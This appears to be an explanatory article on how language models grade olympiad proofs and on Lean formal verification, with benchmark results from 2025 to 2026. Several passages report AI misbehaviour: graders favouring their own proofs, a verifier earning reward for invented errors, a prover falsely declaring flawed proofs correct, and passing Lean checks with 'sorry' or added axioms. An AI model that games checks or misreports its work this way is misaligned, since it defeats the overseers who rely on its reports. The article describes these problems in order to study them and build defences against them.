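Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many, but the other two graders also overmarked them, so something about Gemini's writing may make its proofs look better than they are. However, Gemini was more generous than DeepSeek-R1 on its own proofs and stricter on the other two sets, which suggests self-preference. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek-R1, which overmarked Gemini's proofs by almost as much as its own, while o3 was harshest on its own proofs.

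Each of the three graders had its largest average error on its own proofs, including o3, which tended to undermark them. So a model may be a poor choice for grading its own proofs even when it doesn't favour them.

### Planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues used their 48 USAMO 2025 solutions with planted errors, whereas the studies discussed so far used proofs that models wrote while trying to solve a problem. Planting the errors let them control what was wrong with each proof and how many points it should lose. For each solution, they chose a target mark at random, identified the marking-scheme items the proof would have to fail to get that mark, and damaged the corresponding parts. The most common planted errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems.

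The study tested 20 models as graders, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, no model reached a kappa of 0.70 with the human marks, while the two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Without these materials, the highest kappa was 0.53. Taking the most common mark from 16 runs made the results more stable but only slightly more accurate.

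A few smaller models did worse with the extra material. For example, Qwen3-8B's single-run kappa fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Ospanov and colleagues found that such models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

The reference also made some stronger graders more generous. Both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked more than a point too high on average with the reference and scheme, but about half a point too low with neither. This is probably because a proof with a planted error is an edited copy of a correct solution, so a grader that compares the two finds that they match almost everywhere and can easily miss the one place where they differ.

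Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also built a system called TROJAN to automate it. A model receives the problem, the reference solution, the scheme and a target number of points for each item. It writes a flawed proof, then uses a separate prompt to check whether the flaws match the targets, and revises the proof if they don't. The process stops when the check succeeds twice in a row or after five rounds. In a sample of 50 proofs, the target marks were within one point of the experts' marks 83% of the time.

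The team used TROJAN to make 200 flawed proofs and trained two small graders on them. With the reference solution and marking scheme available, Qwen3.5-9B's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, both models remained below 0.1. The training may have taught the models mainly how to use a marking scheme, and much less how to find errors on their own.

### MABGrader

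Ospanov and colleagues also proposed a different way to choose a mark, called MABGrader, which is based on the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try each machine to learn which are good, but every pull on a poor one is wasted. In MABGrader, the eight possible marks, from 0 to 7, are the machines, or "arms".

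The grader first uses the reference solution and the scheme to write a defence of each possible mark. For a mark of 4, it explains why the proof deserves exactly 4 points. The same model then acts as a judge, and in each round it picks one mark, reads its defence and rates how fair the mark is from 1 to 5. MABGrader converts this rating to a reward between 0 and 1.

Every mark gets one rating to begin with. After that, in round $t$, MABGrader chooses the mark

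$$g_t=\arg\max_{g\in\{0,\dots,7\}}\left[\hat\mu_g+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}\right].$$

Here $\hat\mu_g$ is the average reward that mark $g$ has received so far, and $N_g$ is the number of times the judge has rated it. The system picks the mark for which the sum of the average reward and an uncertainty bonus is highest. The bonus shrinks as a mark receives more ratings, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

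Suppose that in round 12 the mark 6 has three ratings with an average reward of 0.75, and the mark 5 has one rating with a reward of 0.5. Ospanov and colleagues used $c=0.25$. The totals are then

$$0.75+0.25\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 12}{3}}\approx1.07\quad\text{and}\quad 0.5+0.25\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 12}{1}}\approx1.06,$$

so the system rates 6 again. With $c=1$, the totals would be about 2.04 and 2.73, and it would return to 5. A small $c$ makes the search concentrate sooner on the marks that look best.

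The table compares MABGrader with a simpler method, which uses ProofGrader's prompt and takes the most common mark from 16 runs. Both methods had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Model | Kappa, most common of 16 marks | Kappa, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Ospanov and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.4%, but three models improved by 30% to 39% and the best one did not improve. MABGrader seems to help models that use the scheme badly, possibly because it makes them consider low marks as well as high ones. For example, it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average overmarking from 1.33 points to 0.34. Even so, all four models stayed below 0.70.

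### Pass or fail

For many purposes a grader only has to decide whether a proof is good enough. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested whether cheap models can do this as well as expensive ones. The test used 1,000 marked proofs that Luong and colleagues collected from Google DeepMind's internal models. Each grader saw the problem, the reference solution and the general four-mark scale, but not the problem's marking scheme. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

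On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision 87.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.0%. The two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed 85.5% and 84.0%. Failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement, since most of the proofs were wrong. GPT-OSS-120B cost about 0.16 cents per proof and Claude Opus 4.7 about 16 cents.

These differences are too small to show that the cheap models are better. Grayzel claims only that they are no more than five percentage points worse, which the statistical tests support. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% also came from the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook it on the full set of 1,000 proofs.

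Grayzel also combined the two cheap models with a third, Gemma-4-31B. Under a majority rule, a proof passes if at least two graders pass it, and under a unanimous rule, all three must pass it. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that humans also passed, and recall is the share of proofs humans passed that the rule accepted. The counts below follow from the reported rates for the full set, in which humans passed 341 proofs and failed 659.

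| Rule | Good proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | False acceptances | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 311 | 30 | 107 | 0.744 | 0.912 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 277 | 64 | 63 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| Unanimous | 265 | 76 | 45 | 0.855 | 0.777 |

Requiring unanimity more than halves the number of false acceptances compared with a majority vote, but it rejects 46 more good proofs. The same trade-off appeared when Grayzel repeated the experiment on ProofBench, where precision was 0.887 under unanimity and 0.786 under the majority rule. However, the ranking of the individual models reversed, with Gemma going from worst to best and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from best to worst. The effect of the voting rule therefore seems to carry over between datasets more reliably than the ranking of the models.

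The unanimous rule, which required all three graders to accept a proof, produced 45 false acceptances. Of these, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5, and the other 13 had a mark of 3 or less. The graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a proof worth 4 or 5 up to a pass or down to 1.

Precision also depends on what share of the proofs are good. In this set, about a third were, and the unanimous rule accepted 6.8% of the bad ones. Suppose a model solves only 5% of its problems and the error rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 proofs, the rule would accept about 39 of the 50 good ones and 65 of the 950 bad ones. The measured success rate would be 10%, twice the true figure, and most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. The overestimate would probably be smaller in practice, because a very weak model writes few proofs worth 4 or 5. But an automated grader that does well on a balanced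 set can still be unsuitable for measuring success rates near zero.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

Ospanov and colleagues found that no model marks as well as an expert. Their results are still consistent with Grayzel's finding that cheap models mark as well as frontier models, since the cheap DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with their experts better than Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

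Matching an expert's scores is also harder than matching pass-or-fail verdicts. If an expert gives a proof 3 and the grader gives it 0, they agree that it fails, but the difference adds 9 to the squared error that kappa uses. A pass-or-fail test counts only errors that cross the boundary between 5 and 6. Consistent with this, Mahdavi and colleagues found in *RefGrader* that even the single-call grader could recognise complete proofs but struggled with partial credit.

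The proofs also differ from ordinary attempts, whose marks cluster near 0 and 7. Ospanov and colleagues chose their target marks at random, so their set should contain many proofs in the middle of the scale, where graders do worst. A planted error is also in an otherwise correct proof, whereas a model's own failed attempt often has the wrong strategy or the wrong answer, which a grader can quickly spot by comparing it with a reference solution.

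How hard planted errors are for a grader to detect may depend on how closely they resemble real ones. A strong model that nearly solves a problem could produce a proof with one subtle gap, much like those in Ospanov and colleagues' set. As models improve, their failures may look more like planted errors, and results on proofs from the weaker models of 2025 may then overstate the reliability of automated graders.

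### The jury for USAMO 2026

*MathArena* relied on human judges in 2025, but for USAMO 2026 it used a jury of language models, which marked each proof item by item against a scheme written by human experts. The organisers reformatted all the solutions before judging, according to *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* on the news site Intelligibberish. Models have recognisable habits of layout and wording, so a common format makes it harder for a judge to favour its own model's style. It also stops neat presentation from earning points. Even after reformatting, a judge may still favour its own model by accepting a false step that it would have made itself.

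When the judges' marks were within two points of each other, *MathArena* used the lowest. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* describes a similar method for a later test of the model MiniMax M3, using the lower of two judges' marks. Taking the lowest mark works like Grayzel's unanimous rule, because a proof gets 7 only if every judge gives it 7. It also limits self-preference, because a judge that is too generous to its own model cannot raise the mark above the strictest judge's. The two-point condition prevents one very harsh judge from deciding the result alone.

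Taking the lowest mark biases scores downwards. Suppose that each of three judges independently gives a fatally flawed proof full marks 20% of the time and takes a point off a perfect proof 10% of the time. All three would accept the flawed proof only 0.8% of the time, but they would all give the perfect proof full marks only 73% of the time. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so they would accept more flawed proofs than this and give full marks to more perfect ones. For a model that solves almost nothing, preventing false acceptances matters far more than losing the occasional point. For one that solves nearly every problem, as the best models did in 2026, judging errors could account for many of the missing points. Intelligibberish recommends that anyone who uses such a jury also have people verify the results.

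## Checking a proof without an official solution

A system that checks its own drafts during a contest has no official solution to compare them with, and nobody has a solution to an open research problem. In these cases, a grader can judge the proof from only the problem and the proof itself, which is called reference-free grading. The alternative is to write the proof in a formal language and have a computer check it.

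### Why reference-free grading is harder

A complete and correct proof is easy to accept, because a grader can follow it line by line without having solved the problem first. Some flawed proofs are easy to reject, such as one whose central claim has a simple counterexample.

Omissions are harder to detect, since every line of the proof may be true. Suppose a proof handles three cases correctly but omits a fourth. To notice the omission, the grader has to work out the list of cases independently. The grader also has to prove any step described as clear to find out whether it is a detail or the main difficulty. Partial credit depends on how far an argument is from a full proof, which is hard to judge without knowing one. So the grader often has to solve much of the problem as well as look for the error. This helps explain why the best kappa in Ospanov and colleagues' test was lower without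 the reference solution and the marking scheme.

### IMO-GradingBench

Luong and colleagues built IMO-GradingBench to test this skill. It contains 1,000 proofs that Google DeepMind's internal models wrote for the 30 harder problems in the team's collection, and each proof has a human mark from 0 to 7. Grayzel later used the same proofs but gave the graders a reference solution.

The grader must sort each proof into one of the four levels of Luong and colleagues' scale: Correct, Almost, Partial and Incorrect. The levels contain roughly equal numbers of proofs, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. To measure the size of the mistakes, the team converts each chosen level to its points (7, 6, 1 or 0) and averages the distances from the human marks.

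Even a perfect classifier would have some error on this second measure. A proof with a human mark of 4 belongs in Almost, which counts as 6, so classifying it correctly still gives an error of 2 points. Over the whole set, the lowest possible error is 0.27 points, or 3.9% of the 7 points. Labelling every proof Almost would give an error of about 3 points.

| Grader | Right class | Mean error | Mean error in points |
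|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% | 1.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% | 1.44 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% | 1.29 |
| o4-mini (high) | 47.3% | 25.2% | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% | 2.11 |

The system that scored 35 points at IMO 2025 had the smallest mean error, but it misclassified half of the proofs. It chose the right class less often than o3, so its mistakes must have been smaller on average than o3's.

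These results seem to conflict with ProofAutoGrader's high correlations with the experts. Luong and colleagues explain that ProofAutoGrader was given more material, and that the correlations compare averages, in which mistakes can cancel. Suppose four proofs deserve 7, 6, 1 and 0, and a grader gives them 6, 7, 0 and 1. The grader has put every proof in the wrong class, but the average is exactly right. The choice of proofs probably matters too, since half of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are in the two middle classes, where graders do worst.

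### Newer graders

All five graders in the table date from 2025. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on IMO-GradingBench and two other sets of human-marked proofs, again without reference solutions. The graders only had to decide whether a proof was correct, which for IMO-GradingBench meant a human mark of 7. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a grader that rejects everything scores 50%.

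Averaged over the three sets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among four, so the difference between 54.0% and 87.7% does not measure how much graders have improved. If Gemini accepted flawed proofs and rejected correct ones at the same rate, it would still accept about one flawed proof in eight.

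The small models' main weakness was leniency. On average they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but rejected correct ones only 1.1 points more often. Naik and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A grader may repeat the proof's faulty reasoning and approve it, or it may notice that an argument is missing, invent one and give the proof credit for it. The second is a particular risk when grading without an official solution, because a grader working out the solution itself can easily confuse its own argument with the proof's.

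One prompt uses this habit by asking the grader to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs. Naik and colleagues found that different prompts catch different errors, so they combined eight of them in 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one of the sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. A stricter prompt that required a step-by-step check made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

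### Training a verifier

A developer can train a model to find errors instead of relying on prompts. DeepSeek did this for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), training a verifier, a second model that checks the verifier's criticisms, and a proof-writing model that learns to judge its own proofs.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors and gives a score. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it is sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means it is fatally flawed. To get training data, the team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, provided its report has the required format.

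This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof the right score of 0 earns the full reward even if it has invented the error it reports. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

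$$R_V=(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating, from 0 to 1. A right score for an invented reason now earns little or nothing. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The ratings came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward, so some of the rise may reflect reports that suit that model.

The writer produces a proof followed by an assessment of it. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward, again assuming the right format, is

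$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score and $m$ is the rating of the self-assessment. With $m=1$, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Training on final answers does not reward a model for admitting failure. Under this scheme, an honest report of a failed proof earns 0.24, and a false claim of success earns nothing. A correct proof still earns much more, so the writer is also rewarded for fixing the errors it finds. But the reward depends on the verifier's judgement, so a wrong proof that both models accept as correct earns the full 1.00.

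As the writer improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find, so the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues generated many reports on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check whether the reported errors were real. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no report identified a genuine error, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training.

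For the hardest contests, the system wrote and revised many proofs and stopped when one passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then marked the best proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. Its proofs of the 20 problems it fully solved each passed all 64 checks, and on the other four the model usually identified the real errors in its own work. These results are stronger evidence than the paper's comparison on 91 easier problems, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs and the proof-writing model had been trained to satisfy it.

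### False acceptances at IMO 2026

NVIDIA used a similar design at IMO 2026, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The system was built from three versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one with further reinforcement learning (RL), and one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of proofs and assessments. The RL and SFT versions each checked every proof eight times without a reference solution, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks.

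To test this rule, Moshkov and colleagues took 300 proofs from a practice run, deliberately including many that were hard to judge. A jury of three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) considered 123 correct and 177 flawed. The counts below are calculated from the reported error rates.

| Checker | Full marks needed | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 177) |
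|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false acceptances, but it also rejects four out of five correct proofs. This is reasonable during a search, because the system can keep working on a rejected proof, while a false acceptance ends the search with an incorrect proof. It would be a poor way to measure a model's success rate, because it would miss most of the successes.

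One of the two flawed proofs had only a minor gap, and the jury gave it 6. The other, which used an invalid symmetry argument and reached an answer that a counterexample refutes, got 0. All three versions of Nemotron had given this second proof full marks eight times out of eight, so requiring more of them to agree could not have caught the error.

The official IMO marks gave an independent test. The system earned 30 points, with full marks on four problems and 1 point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own checkers had estimated about 32, and so did the outside jury when it marked the proofs later, also without a reference solution. The excess came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both groups of models gave credit that the official graders did not. Neither proof had passed all 16 checks, so the acceptance rule still worked. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot.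 If so, the jury may also have missed flaws in the practice proofs, and there could be more than two false acceptances.

### What Lean certifies

A formal proof avoids shared blind spots about the steps, because a small program checks each of them by fixed rules. In Lean, the proof that odd squares leave remainder 1 on division by 8 can look like this:

```
theorem odd_square (m : ℤ) : ∃ q : ℤ, (2*m + 1)^2 = 8*q + 1 := by
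  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := Int.even_mul_succ_self m
  exact ⟨k, by linear_combination 4 * hk⟩
```

The first line states that for every integer $m$ there is an integer $q$ with $(2m+1)^2=8q+1$. The second line uses the fact, from Lean's library, that $m(m+1)$ is even to write $m(m+1)=2k$. The third line sets $q=k$, and Lean checks the algebra. Without the second line, Lean would reject the proof. It would also reject the false lemma that one of any two even numbers is divisible by 4, however well the surrounding text reads.

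Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement means the same as the original problem. USAMO 2025 Problem 1, for instance, asks for a single $N$ that works for every odd $n>N$. A careless translator might swap the quantifiers and write that for every odd $n$ there is an $N$ such that, if $n>N$, all the digits exceed $d$. This version is trivial, because taking $N=n$ makes the condition $n>N$ false. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof would not solve the olympiad problem.

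When a problem asks for an answer, its formal statement has to contain the proposed answer. On USAMO Problem 5, that answer is "all even $k$", since "all $k$ for which the expression is always whole" is true but only repeats the question. Joseph Myers published Lean versions of the 2025 IMO problems and noted that all five non-geometry problems asked for an answer. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) argued that AI systems starting from formal statements should all use the same agreed version, because otherwise one system may have an easier problem than another.

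A system can also pass the check without proving the agreed theorem, by changing the theorem or adding an assumption. Lean also has a command, `sorry`, that lets a user leave a step unproved while working on the rest. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an additional checker, SafeVerify, which rejects a proof if it contains `sorry` or a new axiom, or if its theorem differs from the agreed one.

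### Systems that translate the problem themselves

Some systems produce the formal statement as well as the proof. Google DeepMind (2024) trained a Gemini model to translate problems into Lean, which gave its AlphaProof system a large library of practice problems. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still learn from proving or disproving the wrong statement, but in a contest they lead the system to solve the wrong problem.

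AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, also translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom (2026) reported that the system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the exam time. The proofs are long by contest standards, and few people would want to read one to learn why the result is true. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 652 lines for Problem A1, 556 for A2 and 1,333 for A3, and the A3 proof contains 78 theorems.

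Magenta, the system of Leang and colleagues, solved all six IMO 2026 problems in Lean. It divides the work among several language models:

1. A reasoner writes an ordinary solution and proposes an answer.
2. A formaliser turns the problem and the answer into a Lean statement.
3. A judge compares this statement with the original problem, and rejects it if a condition is missing, a constant has changed or an added assumption makes it trivial.
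4. A prover writes the formal proof, using the ordinary solution as a plan, and Lean checks it.
5. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is wrong, and sends the work back to the reasoner or the prover.

In one AIME problem, the reasoner got $\pi^7$ instead of the correct $\pi^6$. The formal proof failed, the judge attributed the failure to a mathematical error, and the reasoner tried again. Lean's rejection alone could not have shown that the mathematics was wrong, since a correct solution also fails if its Lean code contains a mistake.

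The third step is the weak point because a language model has to decide whether two statements mean the same thing, so Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate". They expect checking a translation to be easier than producing one, which is plausible, but if the model misjudges, the result can still be a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Choosing between the two kinds of check

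People can check the translation themselves. In Scientific American, Emily Riehl points out that a mathematician who receives a formal proof needs to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement. This saves the most work when there are many attempts. A model that makes 32 attempts at each of six problems produces 192 proofs, but if all the attempts at a problem use the same formal statement, an expert has to check only six statements.

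Formal checking can also find errors that readers have missed. In October 2026, Axiom Math reported that its engineers had found counterexamples to a claim in a published finite group theory proof they were formalising. The theorem is still known to be true because it has other proofs. Some of the company's other Lean results assume theorems from the literature that nobody has formalised. Lean then certifies only that the result follows from those theorems, so a reader has to check the assumptions as well as the conclusion.

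Lean is less useful for marking an existing written proof. Whoever translates the proof into Lean has to supply every detail that the writer left out, and may repair a real gap in the process. Naik and colleagues saw lenient graders make the same mistake. Magenta returns its ordinary solution with the formal proof, but Lean has checked only the formal one, so the ordinary text might still lose points at an olympiad.

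Lean also has no equivalent of partial credit. A proof of USAMO Problem 1 that is complete except for counting the digits deserves 6 points under Petrov and colleagues' scheme, but it does not compile as a proof of the theorem, so it gets the same result as a blank page. Graders could formalise intermediate results and give points for each, but they would have to choose those results in advance, and a proof by another route might not contain any of them.

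When a model rarely succeeds, a language-model grader tends to overestimate its success rate because the grader can accept wrong proofs. If the problems are stated correctly in Lean, a Lean test accepts no wrong proofs, but it tends to underestimate the rate because it misses any correct argument that the model fails to formalise.

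## Scores on the hardest problems, 2025 to 2026

When Petrov and colleagues gave eleven models the USAMO 2025 paper, the best one averaged 12.6 points out of 42, compared with about 14.5 for the students. Seven models averaged 2.0 points or less. The table shows each model's average over four attempts, marked by human judges.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Released after the contest? |
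|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 12.6 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 | unclear |
| o3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.1 | yes |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | no |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | no |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | no |
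| Claude 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | no |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | no |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | no |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | no |

The sources are inconsistent about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Petrov and colleagues count it among the models available before the problems became public, but *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the best score of any model released before the contest as just under 5%. That figure matches the 2.0 points scored by Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1, but not Gemini's 10.3.

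Problems 1 and 4, the only two that most students solved, accounted for 93% of the points in the table. No model averaged more than 0.6 points on any of the other four problems. One complete proof in four attempts would have given an average of at least 1.75, so none of the 176 attempts at these problems earned full marks. The top four models stood out because they could often solve the two easier problems. The other seven produced one complete proof in 168 attempts, Grok 3's solution to Problem 1.

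Price did not predict performance. o1-pro cost $228 to run on the whole test and averaged 1.2 points, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1 cost $0.91.

### New problems and published ones

Scores were also low on IMO-ProofBench, a collection of proof problems by Luong and colleagues. Its harder half, the advanced set, has 30 problems arranged as five olympiad papers. Three papers are new, one is an altered version of IMO 2024, and one is the unchanged USAMO 2025. Between July and September 2025, the team collected one proof per problem from each of 15 systems, and human experts marked the proofs.

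Eleven of the systems, all single models, earned between 2.9% and 20.5% of the points. Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold), a version of the system that earned 35 points at IMO 2025, got 65.7%. The table splits the scores of ten systems by the origin of the problems.

| System | New (18 problems) | Altered IMO 2024 (6) | USAMO 2025 (6) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 65.7% |
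| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's system | 17.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 24.8% |
| Grok 4 heavy | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% | 23.3% |
| o3 | 15.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | 17.5% | 16.7% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 7.1% | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
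| Claude Opus 4 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |

Grok 4 heavy has the widest gap, scoring 76.2% on USAMO 2025 and 11.1% on the new problems. It returned no response to three of the new problems, which counted as 0, but full marks on all three would have raised its score to only 27.8%. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, which here means doing well on problems from the training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Solutions to USAMO 2025 had been online for more than three months when they queried Grok 4 heavy in July 2025.

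A separate experiment by the same team supports this suspicion. Experts reworded final-answer problems from past olympiads, changed the numbers or added irrelevant details. Every model scored lower on the altered versions. Some of these changes also make a problem harder, though, so the drop does not come only from a failure to recognise the original problem.

Familiarity probably doesn't fully explain the USAMO scores. The ordinary Grok 4, which came out at the same time as Grok 4 heavy, scored only 23.8% on USAMO 2025. The tested version of o3 dates from 16 April 2025, about a month after the contest, which left little time to train it on the solutions. It still scored 52.4% on USAMO 2025 and 15.1% on the new problems. The USAMO problems may have suited these models, since Problems 1 and 4 were fairly easy. Luck also matters, because one complete proof is worth 16.7 percentage points in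 a six-problem contest.

The same model can also get very different scores on the same exam. In Petrov and colleagues' test, the May version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points on USAMO 2025. In Luong and colleagues' test, it scored 0, failing even Problem 1, which it had previously solved in four out of four attempts. o3 rose from an average of 9.1 points in the first test to 22 in the second. Human experts marked both tests, but each team used its own prompt and marking scheme, and Luong and colleagues took only one attempt per problem. These tests can distinguish a system that scores 5% from one that scores 65%, but they are a poor guide to smaller differences.

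### IMO 2025 and its sixth problem

*MathArena* tested public models on IMO 2025 soon after the problems appeared, which largely avoids the risk that the models had already seen them. It also gave the models considerable help by letting them choose which proof to submit. For each submission, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them itself in a knockout tournament, and human judges marked only the winner. Each model did this four times per problem.

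GPT-5, which came out a few weeks after the contest, did best with an average of 16.0 points, three short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3, followed by o3 (7.0), o4-mini (6.0), Grok 4 (5.0) and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 (2.9). One judge looked at some of the drafts from before the selection tournament, found many of them very weak, and estimated that without selection the models would probably have scored below 10%.

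The Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems that earned 35 points were not yet public. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, according to Google DeepMind (2025), and three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that 67 of the 630 students won gold medals.

The next table compares these results with Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for the problems, as listed by Epoch AI. A higher rating means a harder problem for humans.

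| Problem | Rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The public models struggled with different problems than humans do. All of them did badly on Problem 1, which has the lowest difficulty rating. It asks about sets of lines that cover a triangle of points, and a human can simplify it by noticing that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Epoch AI notes that even the two gold-medal systems needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, probably because they lack spatial intuition.

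None of these systems solved Problem 6. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

An obvious plan is to leave the diagonal uncovered and tile the rest row by row. The first and last rows need one tile each and every other row needs two, for a total of 4,048. A 4 by 4 grid shows that this is not the best plan. The diagonal method takes six tiles there, but five are enough. In this arrangement each letter is one tile and the dots are uncovered squares:

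```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

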